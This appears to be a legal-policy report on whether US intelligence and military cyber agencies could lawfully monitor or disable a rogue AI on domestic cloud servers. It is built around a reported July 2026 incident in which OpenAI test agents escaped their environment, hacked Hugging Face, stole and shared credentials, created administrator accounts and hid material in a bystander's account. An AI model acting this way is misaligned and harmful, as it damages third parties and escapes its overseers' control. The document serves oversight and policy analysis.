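# Could the NSA or Cyber Command Lawfully Act Against a Rogue AI on US Cloud Servers?

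## The agencies, the servers and the problem

The National Security Agency (NSA) and United States Cyber Command, both part of the Department of Defense, have the federal government's strongest means of breaking into computers and disabling them, but their legal powers to use those means apply mostly abroad. A rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control or authorization of the people responsible for it, could just as easily be running on rented servers in Virginia or Oregon. Could the two agencies lawfully act against it there? The closest thing to a real case came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets.

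### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An agent here is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. To measure how well its models could attack computer systems, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards its commercial products have. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began on July 8, when agents exploited a flaw in an internal service and reached the public internet. They were looking for material that would help them solve their test. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that serve its users. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

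Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, and that the groups published 91 pages on it. They estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. *Part 2*, from andmagazine, repeats that figure and cites METR's count of 1,206 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

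Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It revoked the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to "law enforcement agencies", according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about something that seemed unconnected. Staff following it up on July 20 found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and when the two companies compared their evidence they concluded that they were probably looking at the same intruder. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had understood this on July 16, once Hugging Face's notice appeared, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. On either account, the attack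 had been over for days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI had also had an earlier warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.

OpenAI also carried out the shutdown, starting by halting the tests on July 20. By July 23 it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the research model. Staff then found one more version from the same family, which they shut down on July 29. So a developer with full control of its own machines and strong reason to hurry took nine days to find and shut down the last version.

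Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI reached out about the attack, Fox Business reported, citing Reuters. What the FBI did next is not public. A search of the public record found no evidence that the NSA, Cyber Command or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped detect or stop the attack. CISA is the civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. The lack of evidence does not rule out the agencies' involvement, because the NSA and Cyber Command rarely discuss operations and a quiet phone call would leave no public trace.

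OpenAI had no federal duty to tell any of them, because there is no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, asks policymakers to close that gap. Under an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed on June 2, companies may volunteer their advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. A research model that its developer never plans to release would seem to fall outside that arrangement.

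Washington's visible response came later, in October, when CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI center issued voluntary joint guidance for companies that test AI agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance yet on the subject. The agencies urge developers to adopt technical controls, outside monitoring and "shut down policies" that settle in advance when to take a model or a test offline, but they leave the decision to shut down with the company. By then, Johnson notes, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had also reported models that escaped from tests over the summer and hacked real organizations.

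### What the NSA and Cyber Command do

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on cyberspace operations lists two primary missions for the NSA. The first is to gather signals intelligence, which comes from communications and electronic systems, such as a foreign general's phone calls or the files on a foreign ministry's computers. The second is to protect national security systems, the government networks that carry classified information or run military and intelligence work. A server that an American company rents to run its own AI does not appear to fall under either mission.

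Cyber Command is a military command like those that direct American forces in Europe or the Pacific, but its field is computer networks. It defends the military's own systems, supports other commanders with cyber operations and works to disrupt hackers who threaten the country. Its operational arm, the Cyber Mission Force, consists of 133 teams and had more than 6,200 people when it reached full capacity in 2018.

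The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Cyber Command lists defending "U.S. critical infrastructure and democratic processes from malicious cyberspace actors" as one of the command's four assigned missions. The mission defines what the command should prepare for. The command needs separate legal authority to act inside the country, even though the mission's wording, read alone, could cover a rogue AI in an American data center. The 2024 primer names the Department of Homeland Security as the lead for protecting critical infrastructure at home and says military cyber forces may deploy during a major attack on that infrastructure "only when directed to do so".

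One officer runs both organizations, an arrangement officials call the "dual hat". General Joshua Rudd has held both posts since this spring, and he thanked senators for his recent confirmation in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). The arrangement goes back to Cyber Command's beginnings. When Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the command's creation in 2009, it had few resources of its own and drew on the NSA for people, equipment and money. The two still share a headquarters site at Fort Meade, Maryland, so "Fort Meade" is often shorthand for both.

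The dual hat also has an operational rationale. Spying on a computer and sabotaging it both start with getting in. If the NSA is secretly reading a foreign network that Cyber Command wants to knock out, someone has to decide whether the intelligence is worth more than the attack, which will probably end the NSA's access. A single commander can decide without having to negotiate with a rival. In 2022 the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence sponsored a study of the arrangement, which concluded that separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive". That finding deserves some caution because the officials who sponsored the study also oversee the arrangement, and its conclusion reached the public through General Timothy Haugh, who then held both jobs. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress might want an independent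 study from outside the Defense Department and the intelligence leadership.

The dual hat gives one person two jobs without merging their legal powers. General Rudd may collect intelligence as director of the NSA and conduct military operations as commander of Cyber Command, under a different set of laws in each role. He can't treat a power to watch from one job and a power to destroy from the other as a single authority.

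### Title 10, Title 50, and the difference between watching and breaking

People in this field refer to those two sets of laws by their title numbers in the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes. Title 10 governs the armed forces, including Cyber Command's military operations, which section 394 addresses directly. Title 50 contains most intelligence law, including the statutes on surveillance and covert action.

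If a foreign government is running a sustained campaign of cyberattacks on American elections, and a Cyber Command team takes one of the servers behind it offline in an overseas data center, that is a Title 10 operation. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 lets the Defense Department take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against such a campaign. If an NSA analyst obtains a foreign official's e-mail from an American provider under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), without disabling any server, that is Title 50 work.

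Either Title 10 or Title 50 can cover an operation that disables a computer system. Title 50 covers intelligence collection, but it also covers covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad, sometimes by sabotage, while concealing its role. For a covert action, the president must determine, normally in a written finding, that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and the intelligence committees of Congress must be notified. A secret military cyber operation can look the same from the outside, but Congress has classified it as a "traditional military activity", which needs no finding and is reported to the armed services committees. Two teams could therefore disable the same foreign server by the same method, one under each title, with different people approving the operation and different people in Congress learning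 of it.

Some of the rules for approving military operations are secret as well. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified document from 2018, reportedly lets the president delegate certain decisions on cyber operations to the secretary of defense. Outsiders know its outline only from officials' remarks, not from the text. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish exactly who would sign the order for a given operation.

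Separate rules still apply to gathering information and to effects operations, which are meant to disrupt, disable, alter or destroy a system. OpenAI's cleanup involved both. Its investigators gathered information when they read the agents' messages and preserved their files. They also produced effects in the first hours of July 20, when they shut down six software environments that the models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to pass messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had made for themselves. OpenAI needed nobody's permission for any of this, since the systems were its own. If a Cyber Command team had entered those systems uninvited and done the same things, it would have carried out an effects operation against a private company's computers on American soil.

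### Who controls what on a commercial cloud

Commercial cloud companies rent out computing power, so different parties usually control different parts of the same server.

The provider, at the bottom, owns or leases the building and the hardware, and runs the software that divides each physical machine among many customers. It can switch off a customer's machine, but it does not ordinarily look at what the customer is doing inside.

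The customer controls the inside of what it rents, including which programs run, who has a password and what data is stored there. The July attack shows that an intruder can take over this layer without taking over the provider's. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, was hosting an application that anyone on the internet could reach. OpenAI's agents took over the compartment where it ran and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agents had hacked a customer's assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal told OpenAI that its platform and the isolation between its customers had not been breached. A government team removing the agents from that compartment would have been entering space rented by one innocent party on equipment run by another.

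The company that developed the AI is sometimes also the cloud customer, as OpenAI was for parts of the research environment where its agents ran. It can then cut off the machines, the passwords and the model all at once. But a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't shut the model down when a stranger runs it on a rented server, even if the developer wants to help. That stranger might be on another continent and paying with a prepaid card.

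The hardest layer to deal with is the people who don't know they are involved. On July 10 one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them for other agents to use. From July 9 to July 13 agents also stored stolen credentials and attack code in a real user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". To the provider, such activity can look like an ordinary customer's. To an investigator, the account is both a hiding place for the AI and the private property of a bystander, whose files may be stored alongside the agents'.

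A company can also be both a provider and a customer. Hugging Face provides a service to its users and is itself a customer of a public cloud, so a single intrusion there affects the cloud company, Hugging Face and any users who had data on the affected machines. Each of them can invite the government into its own part of the system, but its right to invite the government into anyone else's is doubtful at best. A lawyer therefore needs to know which company has consented, and to what.

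### Why people look to Fort Meade

CISA would be the natural federal agency to call about trouble on civilian computers, but it has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. The White House budget for the following year proposed cutting up to 766 more positions. One industry source described CISA to Axios as "at the table, not in the game." The agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, and it was not among the first agencies to receive Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company held back from general release because of its hacking ability.

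CISA has since begun to rebuild. MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk* reported that at least 250 recruits held tentative job offers by September, and that the secretary of homeland security had told lawmakers of plans to hire roughly 600 people over a year. The recruits still need security clearances and start dates. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported that CISA still had an acting director in November, Nick Andersen, whose permitted time in the role was running out, and that no nominee was in sight. Staffing may not be CISA's only problem, since some of the experts Axios consulted had doubted its effectiveness before the cuts.

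At Fort Meade, by contrast, the NSA got early access to Mythos, and 2026 is the first year Cyber Command has money set aside specifically for AI programs. The command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said it wants the strongest models it can find, whoever makes them. In an interview for Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), he also ruled out letting such tools act without a human in the loop. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command's Army component is building AI agents for defensive and offensive work, and its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a person still checks everything they do.

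In May General Rudd announced a joint AI task force of the NSA and Cyber Command in an internal e-mail. Three people described it to Politico, and The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* relayed their account. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023, provides most of the technical knowledge. The task force's job is to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on the government's most highly classified networks. Pursuing a rogue AI through a commercial cloud would be a very different job, and nothing public assigns it to the task force. The task force does, however, put people who study what the newest models can do in the same organization as people whose job is to break into computers, and no civilian agency has an obvious equivalent.

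In July that combination would probably have added little once OpenAI knew what was happening. The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, OpenAI wanted to stop them, and it had the passwords. A harder case would involve an AI whose developer has lost control of it or never had any, running on rented or stolen accounts at a dozen providers, some of them slow to respond. Somebody in Washington would then propose giving the job to General Rudd, and a government lawyer would have to say which of his two organizations, if either, could lawfully take it.

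## First establish who, if anyone, is behind the AI

The lawyer's answer depends on four facts: whether a person or government is directing the AI, whether the incident has a foreign nexus (evidence tying it to a foreign government, organization or person), who owns the servers, and whether the AI has harmed anyone. The government may not know any of them in the first hours. In July, Hugging Face published its notice before OpenAI had recognized the intruder as its own, so for several days neither company could have told the FBI who was behind the attack.

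### What the government needs to find out

Someone may still be directing an AI that is called "rogue". If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and uses it, control passes from the developer to that service. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it.

The phrase "loss of control" has the same ambiguity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no common one. An international group of AI experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 reserved the term for systems "outside of anyone's control", which would exclude the stolen model. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include it, because the bill's definition covers, among other things, an AI that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Officials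 who hear the phrase in a briefing should ask whose control the speaker means.

Direction can also be partial. OpenAI set the test that led its agents to Hugging Face, but it never authorized the attack.

A server's location is weak evidence of a foreign nexus, because an AI running in Virginia can rent a machine in Frankfurt and a foreign intelligence officer can rent one in Virginia. Billing records and any instructions someone gave the AI are better evidence, but different companies may hold them. The cloud provider has the billing records, while the instructions, if they survive, are probably inside the customer's rented space.

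Ownership of the servers matters because the NSA protects national security systems. According to Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 formally named the agency the National Manager for these systems' cybersecurity, even where a civilian agency uses them. If the AI has broken into one of these systems, the NSA already has a role in defending it. The agency has no such role on a startup's rented server, even when the same cloud company owns both machines.

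Harm affects how urgent the case is and which crimes someone may have committed. An AI that has copied itself to a rented server and pays its bill may have only breached a contract. Stix and colleagues sort incidents by severity and by how hard they are to contain, and their mildest category covers events below the economic threshold that federal agencies use for a national-level event. This scale can help officials set priorities, but it doesn't create legal authority. If an AI that nobody directs caused a blackout, the blackout could be a national emergency, but that wouldn't make the AI a foreign power.

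### Foreign powers and their agents

Much of the NSA's authority inside the country depends on that term. *Executive Order 12333*, the basic presidential order on US intelligence activities, lets the attorney general approve intelligence techniques that would need a warrant in a criminal case. Before approving one in the United States, the attorney general must find probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

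FISA defines seven kinds of "foreign power" in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. An AI that nobody directs does not fit five of them: foreign governments, factions of foreign nations, foreign-based political organizations, entities that a foreign government openly acknowledges directing and controlling, and entities that it directs and controls without acknowledging it.

The other two do not require a government. One is a "group engaged in international terrorism". A lawyer might argue that 700 cooperating agents are a group, but the statute also requires that their acts be violent or dangerous to human life, cross national boundaries or take place abroad, and "appear to be intended" to coerce. Because the acts need only appear intended to coerce, the lawyer would not have to prove what the software really intends. Stealing passwords from Hugging Face would not qualify. An AI that disabled hospitals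 in several countries and demanded that governments leave it running would come closer.

The last kind is an entity "not substantially composed of United States persons" that engages in the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. On a literal reading, an AI meets the first half of that test because it isn't composed of persons. It would still have to be spreading such weapons, and FISA's definition of them covers explosives, poison gas, toxic chemicals, biological agents and radiation, but not software for breaking into computers.

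An "agent of a foreign power" must be a "person" and, under nearly every version of the definition, must also serve a foreign power. The provisions that can apply to Americans also require the person to act "knowingly". An AI that serves no foreign power fails the test regardless of whether it acts knowingly.

The "lone wolf" provision, which Congress added in 2004, came closer to covering an AI that nobody directs. It applied to a non-US person who engaged in international terrorism, and the government did not have to show a link to a foreign power. It expired on March 15, 2020, except for investigations and offenses that had already begun. A similar provision for weapons proliferation survives. So an AI that nobody directs could be an agent of a foreign power only if it were spreading weapons of mass destruction and the law treated it as a person.

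When a foreign state runs the AI, the lawyer can avoid this puzzle. The state is the foreign power, the officers who launched the AI are probably its agents, and the AI is their tool. The harder case is an AI that a foreign service launched and then lost control of. FISA's phrases "for or on behalf of" and "directed and controlled" fit people who take orders but give little guidance on software that has stopped following orders. The service would still be a legitimate intelligence target, so the lawyer could build the case around the service.

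### Can an AI be a "person"?

FISA's definition of "person" includes any individual and "any group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power". A government lawyer who wanted to target the AI itself would point to "entity". In ordinary speech an entity is anything with a separate existence, and AI researchers already use the word broadly. Chin and colleagues apply it to any actor that can set goals, whether "biological, cyber-physical or social". Congress also chose not to limit the definition to corporations and associations.

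The reply is that "entity" takes its meaning from the words around it, which all refer to people or to bodies that people form. FISA's definition of a foreign power fits that reading, since its entities are "composed of" persons or directed by a government. A 2023 law on trade secret theft similarly defines a person as "an individual or entity" and describes American entities as ones "organized under the laws of the United States". The law on registering foreign agents (22 USC 611) ends its list of foreign bodies with any "other combination of persons".

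These comparisons don't prove what Congress meant in FISA, but the reply is the better reading. Congress wrote the definition in 1978 for spies, terrorists and the organizations behind them. A careful lawyer would also hesitate to base surveillance on the broader reading, because FISA provides criminal penalties and civil liability for unlawful surveillance. And the government would gain little from that reading. Even if an AI is a "person", it is not an agent of a foreign power unless it serves one, outside the narrow case of weapons proliferation.

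The public record alone can't show whether a court or the Justice Department has already ruled on this, because many of the relevant opinions are secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's FISA applications, signed a major opinion on March 17, 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the government had still not released it by October 27, more than six weeks after the legal deadline. A government lawyer would have to check classified opinions as well as published ones.

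### The Americans around the AI

Even if an AI were a person, it would not be a "United States person" under FISA. That term covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and unincorporated associations with a substantial number of citizens or permanent residents among their members. An AI therefore has no protection of its own under that definition.

A developer incorporated in Delaware is a US person, and so is a cloud provider incorporated in Washington State. Their American customers usually are too, including the bystander whose account the AI has taken over. Any attempt to watch the AI is likely to collect information about them. Executive Order 12333 bars the NSA and other intelligence agencies from collecting foreign intelligence in the United States in order to learn about "the domestic activities of United States persons". An AI that was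 built by one American company, runs on another's servers and is damaging a third is therefore among the hardest targets for the NSA to reach lawfully, however dangerous it is. The same software on a foreign military's server would be far easier to justify as a target.

A foreign government's front company can be a US person under FISA but not under Executive Order 12333. Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly sets up a Delaware company and rents servers through it. Under the order, the company is not a US person because a foreign government directs and controls it. FISA excludes a company controlled by a foreign government only if that government openly acknowledges the control. The secret front company can therefore be both a US person and a foreign power under FISA. A lawyer who checks only one definition could apply the wrong protections.

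The order's definition of "foreign intelligence" is broader than FISA's list of foreign powers. It covers information about the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organizations and individuals, or international terrorists. A foreign ransomware gang would count as a foreign organization even if no government controlled it. Information about an AI that escaped from a California laboratory and that nobody directs would fall outside the definition, because it doesn't concern a foreigner. If a foreign government then tried to capture the AI, information about that attempt would be foreign intelligence, but information about the AI's other activities inside the United States would still not be.

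### Is the AI a trespasser?

The Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to intercept other people's communications unless a court order or an exception allows it. In 2001 Congress added an exception for "computer trespassers", which lets investigators monitor an intruder's communications on a victim's computer if the owner consents and certain other conditions are met. The wording of this exception makes it hard to apply to a rogue AI, even though it seems suited to one.

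A computer trespasser is "a person who accesses a protected computer without authorization", according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the act. The argument about "entity" isn't available here because the act's definition of "person" leaves that word out, although Congress used "person or entity" a few lines later to define a "user". The definition of "person" covers government employees and agents, individuals, partnerships, associations, joint stock companies, trusts and corporations. On the plain text, an AI acting for nobody is not a trespasser.

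The act's ban on interception has no such limit. It protects electronic communications, which include nearly any transfer of data over a wire, whoever or whatever sends it. Messages between two AI agents could therefore fall under the ban while the agents themselves fall outside the exception. Congress can hardly have intended to shield an intruding AI more than a human hacker, and a court might look for a way around that result. Until a court finds one, investigators who rely on the exception take a legal risk.

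They could avoid the problem by treating the person or company that deployed the AI as the trespasser. A corporation is a "person" under the act, so OpenAI could in principle be the trespasser in the July attack. But the act excludes anyone whom the computer's owner knows "to have an existing contractual relationship" for access to all or part of the machine. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, though whether its contract covered the computers that the agents attacked is arguable. Because the exclusion depends on what the owner knows, the exception was easier to use while Hugging Face had not identified the intruder. Once the two companies had compared evidence and identified OpenAI's agents, a cautious lawyer would have had to reconsider whether the exception applied.

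The same exclusion applies when a customer rents a server honestly and the AI running on it goes rogue. The customer has a contract with the cloud provider, so the customer is not trespassing on the provider's machine, even if the AI uses it to attack others.

### Four possible answers

If investigators know who is directing the AI, they can tell which body of law to consult first. In three of the four cases below, that includes criminal law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*, the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers seven categories of conduct, ranging from obtaining national security information to knowingly damaging computers with malicious code.

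| Who directs the AI | How the definitions apply | Law to consult first |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | The state is a foreign power, and the people running the AI for it are probably its agents | Foreign intelligence law: FISA and Executive Order 12333 |
| A foreign criminal group | Usually not a foreign power, but information about it is foreign intelligence under the order | Criminal law for the attack on American servers, with intelligence law for watching the group abroad |
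| Someone in the United States | Usually a US person with no foreign power involved | Criminal law, mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, with the Wiretap Act limiting how investigators monitor |
| No one | No definition clearly fits the AI, and the companies around it are usually US persons | The owners' rights over their own systems, with criminal law while investigators look for a responsible person |

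Two bodies of law can apply to the foreign criminal group at once. The FBI can investigate the break-in as a crime while the NSA watches the group overseas. One tool for that surveillance is Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Congress let the section lapse in June, but IBTimes UK reports that a court order allows collection to continue until March 2027.

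Existing law fits worst when nobody directs the AI. One hacking offense in the U.S. Code applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". With no human behind the intrusion, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. A developer whose agents escaped from a test may have been careless without intending any break-in. The FBI can still open a case, because it doesn't know at the start whether anyone is responsible, and finding out is part of the investigation.

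An incident can also move from one row to another. A criminal might launch an AI and then abandon it, or a foreign service might take over one that had been running on its own. Officials should treat the first label as provisional and record what evidence would change it.

### How a wrong label misdirects the response

If officials had decided on July 14 that the intruder at Hugging Face was a foreign intelligence service, they would have turned to overseas networks, and staff at Fort Meade might have started planning against a foreign target. Nobody would have had much reason to call OpenAI, the only company that could shut the agents down. If the attorney general had approved surveillance inside the United States on that theory, the mistake could have led the NSA to collect information about American companies.

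Officials can do just as much harm by deciding that an AI has merely malfunctioned when a foreign service is directing it. They may then leave the developer to deal with it, and the foreign operators can watch the developer's progress and move the AI to new servers before each shutdown. The NSA may already hold intercepts from abroad that would identify the operators, but its analysts won't know to search those intercepts.

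Some people would also benefit if investigators wrongly concluded that an AI had acted alone. A hacker in Ohio whose AI emptied a bank's accounts would be one, and a foreign government would benefit even more. Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition of loss of control, people may "cry wolf" over incidents that fall short of it. Failing to find an operator in the first day is also weak evidence that there isn't one. Investigators should therefore require positive evidence that nobody is in charge, such as a record of the AI's original instructions and how its behavior departed from them.

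The NSA may be the agency best placed to recognize a foreign operator, but it needs evidence of a foreign power before it can use its most intrusive methods inside the country. So the first clues will probably have to come from the companies' logs, an FBI investigation or intelligence the NSA has already gathered overseas.

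## Whether the NSA may monitor the AI

A lawyer at the NSA would first look for permission from someone who controls the server. If a company shows the agency its own logs, which it can often do within hours, the agency avoids most surveillance law. If nobody will give permission, the lawyer turns to Executive Order 12333, which defines the NSA's job, and then to FISA, which requires a court order for most surveillance inside the country. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, applies throughout.

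### What the companies may hand over

If a rogue AI takes over a server that a Denver software company rents in a Virginia data center, the company can copy its own files, logs and bills and give them to the NSA. OpenAI could have done the same in July with the messages its agents left in its research environment. The Denver company should leave out any material it stores for its own users, because they haven't agreed to share it.

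The cloud provider has less freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* describes the Stored Communications Act of 1986 as covering "the privacy of, and government access to" stored communications and related records. Under section 2702 of Title 18, a provider that serves the public may not disclose what its customers store, or give the government records about those customers, unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent. The provider can't consent on the customer's behalf. Similarly, in *Stoner v. California* (1964), where a hotel clerk had let the police into a guest's room, the Supreme Court held that only the guest could waive his right to keep them out.

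A provider may also disclose information when necessary to protect its own rights or property. The Wiretap Act likewise lets a provider monitor live traffic on its network when necessary to run or defend the service. A provider whose machines are under attack can therefore study the traffic, work out what the AI is doing and report it.

A cloud provider may not search its servers as a favor to the NSA. If an official asks for the search, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment then restricts the provider's search as it would the official's. The NSA is in a much safer legal position if the provider searched before contacting it.

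In an emergency, Section 2702 lets the provider disclose communications without anyone's consent if it believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The recipient can be any federal department or agency, so the provider could send the material directly to the NSA. Interference with a hospital's ventilators would qualify, but password theft alone probably would not, and financial loss alone is never enough. The provider may also refuse to disclose anything. The exception covers only communications related to the emergency, so it wouldn't justify an ongoing feed of a customer's data.

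The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separately lets companies give federal agencies technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses an intruder uses. Companies must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The act's original term ended in September 2025, and it has since depended on temporary extensions, so a lawyer would have to check that it was in force when the information was shared.

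### Watching live traffic with permission

Stored files show only what the AI has already done, so the NSA would have to intercept communications to monitor it in real time. The Wiretap Act allows this if one party to the communication consents. When the AI sends commands to a company's server, the company has a good claim to be a party and can let the government monitor them. Similarly, under FISA, intercepting wire communications to or from a person in the United States counts as electronic surveillance only if it happens "without the consent of any party thereto".

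Messages between two copies of the AI are a harder case. If one copy runs on the Denver company's server and the other on someone else's, the Denver company could argue that it is a party to the message because its machine sent it. The counterargument is that the company neither wrote the message nor knew about it. A cautious lawyer would try to get consent from the owners of both servers.

The computer trespasser exception is little help, since its wording doesn't seem to cover an AI acting on no one's behalf. Congress added the same exception to FISA by cross-reference in 2001, so the same problem applies there. The exception is also limited to someone "lawfully engaged in an investigation". The NSA does not investigate crimes, so it would need an intelligence investigation of its own, which would again require a foreign nexus. The FBI could use the exception far more easily.

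### What Executive Order 12333 allows

Even with a company's permission, the NSA needs an authorized purpose to monitor the AI. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, limits the agency to its assigned functions and allows it to collect signals intelligence only for foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, or support of military operations.

If nobody directs the AI, its most plausible link to the NSA's mission is the agency's duty to protect national security systems. If the AI has found a way to break into software that classified networks also use, the NSA has good reason to learn how it did so. The agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already offers defense contractors a free, voluntary service that checks the internet addresses their computers look up and blocks dangerous ones, so a contractor using it would have a contact at the NSA if it found a rogue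 AI on its network.

The order also requires intelligence agencies to use the "least intrusive collection techniques feasible" inside the United States. DoD Manual 5240.01, which the defense secretary and the attorney general approved in 2016, turns that phrase into a sequence of steps for collecting information about US persons. The NSA must first try public sources or the consent of the person concerned, and then cooperating sources. It may consider other techniques only after that, and it must leave those that need a warrant or the attorney general's approval until last. So an analyst who wants to know what the AI did inside the Denver company must ordinarily ask the company before proposing to tap its server. The requirement applies only where the less intrusive technique is feasible. If the AI was reading the company's e-mail, a written request might warn it, so it would be better to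 ask by telephone.

The manual's rule on threats to safety comes closest to covering an undirected AI. The NSA may intentionally collect information about a US person only if the information is necessary for an assigned function and fits a listed category. One category covers information needed to protect the safety of any person or organization. It usually requires a foreign connection, but not if the head of the agency determines that someone's life or physical safety is reasonably believed to be in imminent danger. The director could make that determination if an AI was shutting down a city's water treatment plants. The determination would satisfy the category requirement, but the NSA would still need an assigned function, and a wiretap would need separate authorization.

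Section 2.5 of the order lets the attorney general approve more intrusive methods against foreign powers and their agents, but it also requires the attorney general to follow FISA. The attorney general's approval therefore can't replace a court order where FISA requires one.

Section 2.4 is less well known but may matter more to the NSA. It reserves physical searches without consent inside the United States almost entirely for the FBI. It makes exceptions for military counterintelligence units searching military personnel and for the CIA searching certain property already in its possession, but none for the NSA.

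A president can rewrite any of these rules without asking Congress, and may not have to publish the change. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president may depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. The public text therefore may not match the rules the NSA is following. But a president can't use an executive order to amend the Stored Communications Act, the Wiretap Act or FISA.

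### When FISA applies to a server

FISA lists four kinds of electronic surveillance. One concerns radio and would rarely matter in a data center. Another covers intercepting the communications of a particular, known US person in the United States by intentionally targeting that person. The NSA could argue that this definition doesn't apply because it was targeting the AI, not the Denver company.

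That argument fails for the kind of surveillance that FISA's consent rule was written to cover, because the definition of that surveillance doesn't depend on who the target is. It covers the contents of any wire communication to or from a person in the United States, if the government acquires them in the country without any party's consent. The AI's exchanges with the outside world would often qualify, since a company or an individual is usually at the other end.

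FISA appears to leave a gap inside the data center. A "wire communication" must be traveling over a line operated by a common carrier, a company that carries traffic for the public. A cloud provider's private cables between its own machines may not meet that test. FISA's remaining kind of surveillance closes most of the gap. It covers using a monitoring device in the United States to acquire information "other than from a wire or radio communication" when a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy and the police would need a warrant. Software that the NSA planted on the Denver company's server to read its memory would fit that description.

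The government might reply that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in what a rogue AI does, since no court has recognized one in an AI and a hacker generally has none in a machine he has broken into. But the Denver company still keeps its own files on that server, and it may have a reasonable expectation of privacy in those. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in e-mails stored with a provider, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for location records held by a phone company. Neither case involved a rented server, but a lawyer would be taking a serious risk by assuming that the company had no privacy there.

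Breaking into the server to copy its files could instead count as a physical search, even if nobody went near the building. FISA's definition in the U.S. Code includes "examination of the interior of property by technical means". The fuller text on CustomsMobile excludes anything that already counts as electronic surveillance, so the government has to decide which category the operation falls under before it applies to the court. If it is a physical search, Executive Order 12333 leaves it to the FBI rather than the NSA, even with a valid court order.

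The definition also covers searches meant to alter information or property, so an official might consider using a search order to disable the AI. FISA makes that difficult, because the government must certify that a significant purpose of the search is to obtain foreign intelligence.

### The court order and the seven-day emergency

To get a surveillance order, the government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court with the attorney general's approval. It must describe the target, swear to the facts behind its suspicions and propose rules limiting what it keeps and shares about Americans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court hears only the government's side. To grant the order, it must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using, or is about to use,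 the place or facility to be monitored.

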